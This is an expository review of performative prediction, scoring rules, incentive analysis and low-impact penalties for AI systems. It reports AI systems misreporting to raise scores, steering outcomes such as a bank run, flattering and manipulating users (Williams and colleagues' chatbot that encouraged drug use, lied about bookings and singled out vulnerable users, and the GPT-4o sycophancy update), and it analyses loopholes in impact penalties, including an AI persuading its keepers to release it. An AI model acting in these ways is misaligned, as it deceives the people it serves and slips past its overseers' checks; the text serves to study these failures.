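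Retraining tends towards stability. If the company's forecaster starts at 6 and then always announces the last profit she observed, her forecasts are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and they keep approaching 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the slope of the error. With squared error and the company's rule, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.6, so the condition holds. Each round removes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5.

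### Why accuracy scores can favour extreme reports

For forecasts of uncertain events, a designer would normally use a *proper scoring rule*. This is a reward that is highest, on average, when the forecaster reports her true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error is a common example, with the lowest error earning the highest reward. If the forecaster announces probability p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is

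(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second is the penalty due to the event's unpredictability, which is largest when q is one half. If the forecaster can't influence q, she can't change the second term, so the best report is p = q.

Suppose announcing p makes the event's probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p. The fixed point is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Substituting for q gives an expected squared error of 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

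| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Cost of misreporting | Cost of unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only honest report, 0.5, gets the worst score. The best reports are 0 and 1, though both are wrong by ten percentage points. Announcing 1 raises the event's probability to 0.9, and the gain in predictability far outweighs the penalty for the false report.

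Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits the model to the world as it is, from *steering*, which moves the world to where the model's error is lower. For an event with probability 0.5, changing the forecast from 0.5 to 1 worsens the fit to the existing world, raising the expected error from 0.25 to 0.5. Steering then cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1. A forecaster who looks only at the final score can't tell whether learning or steering produced it.

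This is one case of a general result. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes the true belief the only best report), there are situations where the only fixed point is not the best report. They also show that such cases are typical. If people's reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point strictly between the extremes is zero. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) similarly found, using a model that also includes audits, that a proper scoring rule can reward an expert for manipulating the world.

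A misreport can be larger when the forecast has less influence. If each extra point of announced probability moves the true one by only half a point, instead of 0.8, and the fixed point is just under 0.5, the best-scoring report is 0, but the event's actual probability is almost 0.25. The error is nearly 25 percentage points, compared with 10 in the earlier case, because the event's probability follows the forecast less closely. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with random reactions, and found that errors above 5 to 10% were common.

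Oesterheld and colleagues show that when there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the event, she can choose a scoring rule under which the best report is as close to honest as she likes. But the stakes have to vary enormously with the probability, as if she paid a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

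Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the mismatch between the forecast and the probabilities that follow it. In the table, this means using the misreporting column and ignoring the unpredictability column, which makes 0.5 the best report. But nobody observes q directly. If the same forecast applies to two independent events, y₁ and y₂, each recorded as 1 or 0, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals the misreporting penalty on average. A hospital may have enough similar patients to use an estimate like this, but a national election provides only one outcome.

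All of these results concern which report would score best. They don't show that a particular system trained on past forecasts would find that report.

### When several forecasts would come true

Even a forecaster who always reports fixed points may have a choice to make. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces probability p, the probability of a run becomes

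p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The subtracted product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of those forecasts comes true. The newspaper can accurately report that the bank is probably safe or that it will probably fail. Requiring forecasts to match outcomes doesn't determine which report to publish, even though depositors would prefer one over the other. This case is open to Heitzig's objection that an oracle which picks one self-confirming answer is making a choice nobody delegated to it.

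If the newspaper instead updates its forecast repeatedly to match the risk it has just created, the result depends on where it starts. A first forecast of 0.59 leads to slightly lower ones and eventually to 0.1. A first forecast of 0.61 drifts up to 0.9. Two points of difference on the first day, which could easily come from noise in the data, end up as a difference of 80 points in the chance of a run. (This assumes that readers react in the same way every time, which real depositors might not.)

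A scoring rule ranks the three fixed points by expected accuracy, regardless of what is good for the bank. With squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09, and 0.6 is worse at 0.24. The best-scoring report overall is 1, which is not a fixed point. Reporting that a run is certain makes its probability 94.6%, so the expected error is only 0.054, lower than for any other report. An AI system that understood the readers well enough and chose its forecasts purely for expected accuracy would cause the run.

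### Calibration is always possible, and may be worthless

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which she assigns a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she announces. The threshold in the Covid-19 example seemed to rule out calibration. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to calibration, however abruptly people react, if she can randomise her forecasts. It also gives an efficient method for learning such forecasts from observed outcomes, which the 1954 arguments did not.

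His example is an event whose probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower when it is above 50%. No single forecast is correct. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to decide between announcing 50% and announcing a tiny bit more than 50%. After the first announcement the event happens 51% of the time, and after the second about 49% of the time. The errors cancel, so no test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike could detect them.

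These forecasts are also useless, because they are always close to 50% and their expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If she announced 0% or 100% instead, the event would have a probability of 1% or 99% respectively, and the expected squared error would be 0.01. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, had already proved that a stable model can have the highest possible error when each model is judged on the world it produces. They compare such a model to someone in an echo chamber, whose earlier statements keep him from hearing anything that contradicts him.

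Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer. Oesterheld and colleagues treat any incentive other than honest reporting as a problem, and say that an oracle would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all. They disagree partly about what a forecast is for. A school that predicts which pupils will drop out wants its predictions to reduce dropouts, and would accept lower accuracy in exchange. But lower error alone is a poor reason to steer. In Perdomo's example, announcing 0 and announcing 1 are equally accurate, so if the event is a bankruptcy, accuracy gives no reason to prevent it rather than cause it. Someone has to decide which outcome is better. Perdomo points to objectives that reward the desired outcome directly, and a system with such an objective is no longer just predicting.

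### Hospitals, lenders and roads

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, uses two hospital models to show how a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. One predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after going home. Staff offer extra follow-up care to patients rated high-risk, which can prevent the predicted return. The other predicts which patients will die. Doctors who see a high probability of death may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

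A model looks less accurate than it is when people act on its predictions and prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of patients has a 40% chance of returning to hospital without follow-up calls and a 15% chance with them, and that the hospital calls everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The model predicts 40%, the hospital calls, and 15% return. If engineers retrain the model on those records, it predicts 15%, the calls stop, and 40% return. Retraining it again restarts the cycle. Perdomo notes that such thresholds are common and that school counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cut-off.

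The model that predicts deaths has the opposite problem, which is more dangerous because the records make the model look accurate. If doctors withdraw treatment because the model wrongly gave a patient a 95% chance of dying, and she then dies, her death counts as a correct prediction. Retraining on such cases reinforces the error. The hospital would need to know what happened to similar patients whose treatment continued to discover the mistake.

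*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), another survey, includes the example of a navigation system that causes a traffic jam by sending too many drivers down the same shortcut. The prediction that the shortcut is faster is false by the time most of them reach it. Nobody intended this, whereas schools that predict graduation rates want their low forecasts to turn out wrong.

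Most of these cases are easy to believe, but they explain a mechanism without measuring its effect. To say how many deaths a mortality model causes, researchers would need to know how often doctors change treatment because of it and how many of those patients would otherwise have lived. These links between belief, decision and outcome are hard to measure for any kind of advice.

### Forecasting the consequences of each option

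A forecaster can avoid the circularity by predicting what would happen under each possible response. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could predict an applicant's risk of default at each interest rate, instead of making one prediction that changes when the bank sets the rate. In the Covid-19 example, Boeken and colleagues replace the impossible single forecast with two, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it, and both are correct whatever the government does.

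This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the responses it lists. A flood forecast might give expected deaths with and without an evacuation order, but residents who read it could leave before the official decides. The number of deaths without an order would then depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, knowing only which variables can affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast cannot affect the outcome except through the listed responses.

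Conditional forecasts don't remove the incentive to steer either. Suppose a doctor asks a forecaster about two drugs and prescribes the one with the higher predicted chance of recovery. The true chances are 60% with drug A and 10% with drug B. The forecaster's score is the squared error of her forecast for the drug that the patient takes. If she reports honestly, the doctor prescribes A, and her expected error is 0.24. If she reports 0% for A and 10% for B, the doctor prescribes B, which lowers the patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points but reduces her expected error to 0.09. Her forecast for B is accurate, and nobody tests her false forecast for A because the patient doesn't take it.

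Boeken and colleagues show that a designer can fix this by basing the forecaster's reward partly on the decision-maker's goal, here the patient's recovery. The forecaster then gains by steering the doctor towards drug A. But this gives her a stake in what happens to the patient, and the original reason for building an oracle was to avoid giving a powerful system any stake in the outside world.

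## When training rewards influence over people

In the example of the two drugs, the forecaster misreported drug A because her score depended on which drug the patient took. Most effects of an answer don't change its score. When a weather service forecasts rain, umbrella sales go up, but those sales don't affect training if engineers score the forecasting system only on whether rain fell. If an umbrella shop instead trained the system on the shop's revenue, forecasts that exaggerate the chance of rain would score better, and training would make them more common.

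On a given day, the two systems might return the same forecast and lead to the same number of umbrella sales. For the first system, the extra sales are a by-product of answering, and further training affects them only by making the forecasts more accurate. Further training of the second system pushes sales up, regardless of the effect on accuracy.

### Which arrow creates the incentive

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, offered a way to tell such cases apart before anyone trains a system. In a *causal influence diagram*, arrows run from causes to effects, and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. For an adviser that earns a point whenever a user presses a thumbs-up button, a simple diagram is

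answer → user's belief → user's action → reward

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a way to raise its reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved a test for this that needs only the diagram. The incentive is possible if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward. Otherwise it is impossible, provided that the diagram is right. Here the user's belief and her action both lie on such a path.

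The last arrow is the one that creates the incentive. Suppose the adviser forecasts river levels, and the company ignores the button and scores each forecast against the river gauge. The diagram then splits in two:

answer → reward

answer → user's belief → user's action

The answer is as persuasive as before, and an official may evacuate a city because of it, but her beliefs and actions don't affect the reward. This holds if the company checks the height of the river, which an evacuation doesn't change. An evacuation does change the number of deaths, so scoring a forecast of deaths would make the reward depend on the official's response again. If human experts scored the answer, the reward would depend on what they believe.

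The formal definition compares two expected rewards. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every best policy (a policy being a rule for choosing decisions),

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

U is the total reward and o is what the system observes before it decides. The right-hand side is the expected reward under the system's best policy. The left-hand side is the expected reward if the system made the same decision but X took the value it would have had under a different decision, d.

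Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that chooses between political and apolitical posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that political posts make a user angry. She clicks on 50% of political posts when angry and 30% when calm, and on 40% of apolitical posts when calm. The policy that gets the most clicks is to show her political posts, because she clicks on 50% of them. If she saw the same posts but stayed as calm as apolitical posts would have left her, she would click on 30%. Because the two figures differ, there is an incentive to influence her state of mind. Making her angry is the only reason to show her political posts, since she would click more on apolitical posts if she stayed calm.

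The diagram alone can't supply these numbers. A route to the reward means only that some set of numbers would create an incentive, and Everitt and colleagues note that the method can't compare the strength of different incentives. The method is more useful for ruling out incentives.

### Incentives that nobody designed

A designer can unknowingly reward a system for influencing people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its designers want it to learn what readers like, but the score also rises if readers become easier to predict, perhaps because moderate readers leave. Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data *auto-induced distributional shift*.

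An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the training method would tend to find that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. Designers often rely on an incentive being present but not revealed. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click cannot learn that today's article will make the reader more predictable next month.

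To test how reliable this gap is, Krueger and colleagues built a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move. They set the learner to maximise only its score on the current move, so it should never cooperate, and with an ordinary training method it almost never did. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The reward had not changed, but copies that had cooperated earlier now earned more points, so the selection step favoured them.

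One simple learning method failed the test even without the selection step. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last move, it cooperated mainly when it was already benefiting from earlier cooperation, and its estimates attributed that benefit to the current move.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made readers' interests drift faster and further. This shows that engineers can increase such an effect by changing the training method for unrelated reasons, such as speed. It doesn't show that real news services change their readers, because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on readers. A remedy that moved learners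 between environments, so that they didn't benefit from the changes they had made, worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

Two years later, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to plan ahead, because companies had begun training them to maximise engagement over long periods. An *induced preference shift* is a change in what users want caused by what the system shows them. In their simulation, users gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy with the available content. Some preferences also make users choose more consistently, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them.

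Carroll and colleagues evaluated each recommender's choices by three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
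| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the resulting recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. A company that measured only engagement would have preferred planning ahead. The penalty favored content that users would also have valued under the other two sets of preferences, and it reduced engagement by 30%.

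Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender would be rewarded for shifting users' preferences, and they say that not every real setting is like this. Their more practical contribution was a way to estimate such shifts before a company releases a recommender. They trained a model of users on simulated click histories, without data on the users' preferences, and its estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one.

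### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Carroll then worked on the same problem in chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated what it wrote. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled the best-rated ones thumbs-up and the worst-rated ones thumbs-down, and trained the model to write more like the thumbs-up ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings.

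| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learnt to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or raise doubts about the trip |
| Advice on a harmful act, such as trying smoking | The user doing it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
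| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly even with extreme views |

The advice setting includes every step in the diagram. The reply changes what the user believes about smoking, she tries a cigarette and enjoys it, and her good mood raises her later ratings of the chatbot. Williams and colleagues concede that this doesn't realistically describe users in general. The booking setting is more plausible because users can't see whether the tool worked, and a false belief that it did is enough to get a thumbs-up.

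The model began giving harmful replies within a few rounds. Such ratings did not guarantee this outcome, because outside the advice setting almost all of the model's replies were harmless at first, and it could find better-rated ones only by producing them by chance. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

Most people in therapy presumably don't want a therapist to encourage a relapse. The researchers therefore divided the simulated therapy users into those who rewarded harmful encouragement and those who rewarded good advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at their group, for example by implying that someone was gullible or made her own decisions. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learnt to give them harmful encouragement while still giving the others appropriate advice. It also did so when the descriptions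 distinguished the groups by something other than gullibility.

A small group can have this effect because the model can treat users differently. If 20 of 1,000 users reward encouragement and the other 980 punish it, encouraging everyone would sharply lower the average rating, but encouraging only the 20 would raise it slightly, with no lower ratings from the others to offset the gain. This selective behavior is also hard to notice, since an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a user from the vulnerable group.

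Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. They first added standard safety examples to the training data, but this did little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learnt to discourage users from travelling, which was harder for GPT-4o-mini to recognise as harmful.

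Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the problem, with the trained models scoring no worse than the original. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all, probably because the benchmark questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left the harmful replies largely in place, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the fix had worked.

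The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. In rare cases it described a plainly harmful aim. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model arrives at an answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the model's intent.

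The main weakness of these experiments is that no real person took part. The researchers set up the simulated users to reward harm, so the study doesn't show how many real users would. The closest evidence from real people that Williams and colleagues cite is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgements led models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators resembled the annotators whom developers pay to rate replies. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, but it has much more information about a user who has just described her divorce.

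### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April, and the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI saw that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

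Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting evaluators' quirks to make replies look better without being better. OpenAI's explanation of the April update fits this description. The company trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

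OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the update also included memory changes and more recent data. Its account gives no results from training the model with each change removed in turn, the obvious way to separate their effects. The account supports the view that user ratings contributed to the behaviour, but not that they would have produced it by themselves.

The failure to catch the problem is better documented. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the users had reacted well. A trial that measures success by how much users like a model can't reveal that the model has become too good at pleasing them.

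In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should discourage advice that users soon regret. But the reward still depends on the user, and this approach rewards changes in what satisfies them over a longer period. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that planned ahead shifted preferences more than the short-sighted one did.

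In a 2026 comparison of AI advice with advice from crowds, Cheng and colleagues showed that sycophancy was not limited to that update. But the comparison doesn't identify the cause. Models may learn to agree with people from the text they first train on, from later training on human ratings, or from both. In 2024, Williams and colleagues still considered it somewhat unclear how much each contributes.

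### When incentive and effect come apart

A diagram is not enough to conclude that a chatbot manipulates its users. Krueger and colleagues' ordinary learners had an incentive to cooperate and almost never did. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, which in theory gives a model more opportunity to benefit from influencing people. Harmful behaviour did not increase much, apparently because training became too unstable for the model to exploit that opportunity. Better methods might fix the instability, so a reassuring test result applies only to the training method that produced the model.

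Evidence that a system has learned to pursue an incentive has to come from its behaviour. Researchers can compare the model before and after training on the suspect reward, with everything else unchanged, or they can change only the cue that indicates what a user will reward. Williams and colleagues took the second approach with two nearly identical users who differed in their described character, and the same model gave them very different advice. If a company found the same pattern in its own chatbot, it would have much better evidence than complaints about flattery.

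Large effects can also occur without any incentive. The short-sighted recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation did not plan to change users' preferences, but it still moved them in the same direction as the long-term one, though less far. The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes such cases. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy might affect some variable in the same way without gaining anything by it. For example, a flood adviser trained only on gauge readings may tend to round down. If a thousand officials rely on it, this could lead to many deaths, even though those deaths would not affect its reward.

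Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, say that removing the incentive is enough only if the aspect of the world in question is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many directions and can think for themselves, but this is a hypothesis, and they say nobody yet knows how to prove that kind of stability. The persuasion experiments with voters don't settle the question, because researchers told those models to persuade. The hypothesis also becomes less plausible if a large share of the population gets its political information from the same few models, because people would then no longer hear arguments from many directions.

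Removing an incentive to change people is also different from adding an incentive to keep them the same. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer the former, because people often change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. A system whose reward doesn't depend on a user's opinions can give her that argument. But if its reward falls whenever her opinions change, it again has an instrumental control incentive on them and may score better by withholding the argument. Carroll and colleagues recognise this danger in their own penalty, and say that nobody should want a recommender that actively tries to keep preferences from changing.

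## How impact penalties score an answer

The penalties researchers have designed for low-impact agents apply to almost any kind of change, not only to shifts in users' preferences. If a penalty counts what a reader does with an answer, an adviser can score best when readers mostly ignore it. But an adviser can change the world through its readers without being penalized if the penalty excludes their actions.

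### Comparing the world with and without the system

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs (X) with the world in which it never starts (¬X). To ignore differences between individual atoms, they describe each world by a long list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. They treat two worlds with the same values on the whole list as the same world, which is known as *coarse graining*.

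If V is a complete list of values, the penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum is over all possible lists of values. R is therefore the largest change in probability that running the AI makes to any of them. The AI works this out from its own estimates, so nobody has to measure the air pressure in Dhaka. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, varied enough that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. The electricity use of the whole county can stay on the list if the AI's share is too small to notice.

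The probabilities are forecasts, so the capricious voter's breakfast can go almost unpenalized even if it decides the election. If the AI can't predict how apricots will affect his vote, Alice's chance of winning is about the same given X and given ¬X, and the breakfast adds almost nothing to R. But if a better AI knows that apricots would raise Alice's chance from 50% to 90%, the same breakfast has an R of 0.4.

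Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI's limited foresight helpful because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones. But this means an AI adviser that understands its readers poorly gets a lower penalty than one that understands them well, even if both have the same effect on their readers.

### Scoring the flood

In the flood example, the official orders an evacuation with probability 0.2 if she gets no answer, 0.3 after a hedged answer and 0.9 after a plain "evacuate". Assume that the probability would also be 0.2 in a city that never had the adviser, and that the only variable on the list is whether the city evacuates. R is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the plain answer and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for the hedged one.

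Suppose the designers give the plain answer a task score of 1, the hedged answer 0.8 and silence 0. The adviser picks the output with the highest value of U = u − μR, where u is the task score, R is the impact penalty and μ is the penalty's weight.

| Output | Task score u | R | U if μ = 0.2 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 10 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "evacuate" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.3 | −6 | 68 |
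| Hedged answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 356 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 404 |

The adviser gives the plain answer only if μ is below 1/3, hedges if μ is between 1/3 and 8, and stays silent if μ is above 8. With any μ above 1/3, therefore, at least 288 more people die in expectation.

A designer who knew all these numbers would set μ below 1/3, but in practice she would have to find a safe setting without them. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that she could misjudge whether a setting is safe, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that she can't.

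The hedged answer has a low R because the official mostly ignores it. A plain answer would also have a low R if she distrusted the system, so the penalty on advice rises with people's trust in the adviser. For example, if her distrust meant that "evacuate" raised the probability of the order only from 0.2 to 0.25, R would be 0.05, and saying it would score higher than staying silent for any μ below 20.

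The penalty also creates an instrumental control incentive, even for a flood adviser scored only against the river gauge. Subtracting μR makes the adviser's reward depend on the official's decision, so the adviser can gain by weakening its own influence on that decision. For example, it might put its recommendation on page 14 of a long report if it would still get a full task score.

Telling people to do what they already intend also incurs little penalty. Suppose the river is harmless but the official is 90% likely to order an evacuation. A correct answer of "stay put" that cuts this to 20% has an R of 0.7, while an answer that agrees with her has an R close to zero. An impact penalty could therefore encourage an AI system to agree with users, as training on their approval does, even if users never rate its answers.

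### Choosing what to measure

These scores depend on what the list includes. If it contained only the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation of Io, R would be about zero for every answer, because an evacuation affects neither. Naiff and Goel illustrate the opposite mistake with an AI whose actions might unbalance the Earth very slightly and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. A useful list therefore has to reflect what people care about.

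A long list of variables creates a further problem if the formula is taken literally. The maximum is over complete lists of values, so each extra variable splits the probabilities into smaller pieces. If the list also includes a fair coin toss unrelated to the flood, "evacuation and heads" has a probability of 0.45 after the plain answer and 0.1 after silence, so R falls from 0.7 to 0.35. With 30 coins, R is less than a billionth.

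Armstrong and Levinstein expect extra variables to make the penalty harder to evade, which would be right if the AI had to keep each variable close to its baseline separately. But the formula as written would allow almost any change that left enough of the variables unpredictable. Adding up all the differences, instead of taking the largest, would solve this because the coins don't affect the total. Armstrong and Levinstein say softer versions of the maximum could also work.

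One of their alternative measures is how much running the AI changes the expected values of many different *utility functions*, which are numerical scores for how good an outcome is. They want these functions to cover roughly everything people might care about. If one function counts survivors, the plain answer changes its expected value by 336 and the hedged answer by 48. The ratio is still seven to one, so this measure also favours hedging.

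Another of their measures treats an AI as low-impact if nobody could later tell that it had existed. They imagine an ideal observer who looks at data from, say, 50 years in the future and detects the AI if the data favour its presence or absence by more than ten to one. The less data the observer needs, the greater the AI's impact.

Suppose the only surviving data is whether the city evacuated. An evacuation is 4.5 times as likely with the plain answer as without it (0.9/0.2), and no evacuation is 8 times as likely without the answer (0.8/0.1). Neither ratio reaches ten, so the AI would go undetected even though its answer saves 336 lives in expectation. If the same thing happened independently in two cities, two evacuations would be about 20 times as likely with the AI as without it, which is enough to detect it.

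### Exempting the message

To exempt a message, O, from the penalty, Armstrong and Levinstein add it to both sides of the comparison:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

The formula now compares a world where the AI ran and sent O with a world where the AI never ran but O appeared anyway. To make the second world possible, a backup system sends a random message whenever the AI is off. Eight random letters spell "evacuate" only about once in 209 billion attempts, but this rarity doesn't affect the comparison because the formula uses only the cases where the random message matches O.

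In those cases, the official sees the same word on the same screen. If she can't tell who or what produced it, she orders the evacuation with probability 0.9 in both worlds, so R = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The hedged answer also has an R of 0. The two answers then differ only in task score, so the adviser returns "evacuate" whatever the value of μ.

However, any other effect of the words also goes unpenalized. If a message persuades the official to open the wrong floodgates, she would have opened them after reading the same random message, so R is still 0 no matter how many people drown. Instructions for building a second AI that has no impact penalty would also go unpenalized, because engineers who followed them would build the same machine in both worlds.

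The exemption covers what people do because of a message, but not what the AI itself does later. Suppose the AI persuades its keepers to open the box. Given ¬X, they open it and find nothing running. Unless someone then switches the AI on, what it does after escaping happens only given X, so R counts it.

The answer is exempt from the penalty because designers can't list all the harms they want to avoid, but they often know what benefit they want. The exemption allows that benefit, while the penalty still discourages the AI from hacking other computers or building machines. Armstrong and Levinstein call the exemption an *unsafe output channel* because it concentrates the danger in the message without making the message safe. Making it safe requires some other precaution, such as restricting what the AI can output.

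### Exempting a successful result

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals exempts a result instead of a message. An investor asks the AI which of 1,000 stocks to buy, and if the AI is off, a random picker chooses one. A year later, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others, the investor announces that the advice was good. If A is this announcement, the penalty becomes

R = max |P(V | X, A) − P(V | ¬X, A)|

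The world where the AI's advice succeeded now has to resemble the world where a random pick succeeded. The AI has been described as a "probability pump" because it makes a result that could have happened by luck much more likely. The chance of success without the AI shouldn't be too low, because then the comparison world would itself be very unusual, and resembling it would be less reassuring.

The penalty refers to the announcement because an announcement is easier to define than getting rich. Telling the AI to bring about the announcement would be dangerous, since the AI might threaten the investor until he made it. But the penalty uses the announcement only to pick out successful cases for comparison from a world without the AI, where the announcement is a reasonable sign of success.

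This penalty could distinguish between the adviser's accurate flood forecast and a false report that a dam has burst upstream, even if both lead to the same evacuation. Exempting the message removes the penalty for both. If A is an announcement that the evacuation went well, the false report still leaves a city full of people who believe that a dam burst. Few successful evacuations without the AI would leave people with that belief, so R is higher for the false report, provided that the list includes something that reflects the belief.

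The stock example doesn't account for performative predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein put the chance of a successful random pick at 1 in 1,000, which assumes that the recommendation doesn't move the price. If thousands of investors follow it, their purchases push the price up, however the stock was chosen. Random picks then succeed more often, and the penalty exempts gains that come from readers' reactions rather than from the quality of the advice.

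### Splitting an answer between two AIs

In another example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI wouldn't supply the coordinates, because saving the planet is an enormous change. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore divide the task between two AIs. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob supplies the y-coordinate, and the penalty applies to each only in worlds where the other is off.

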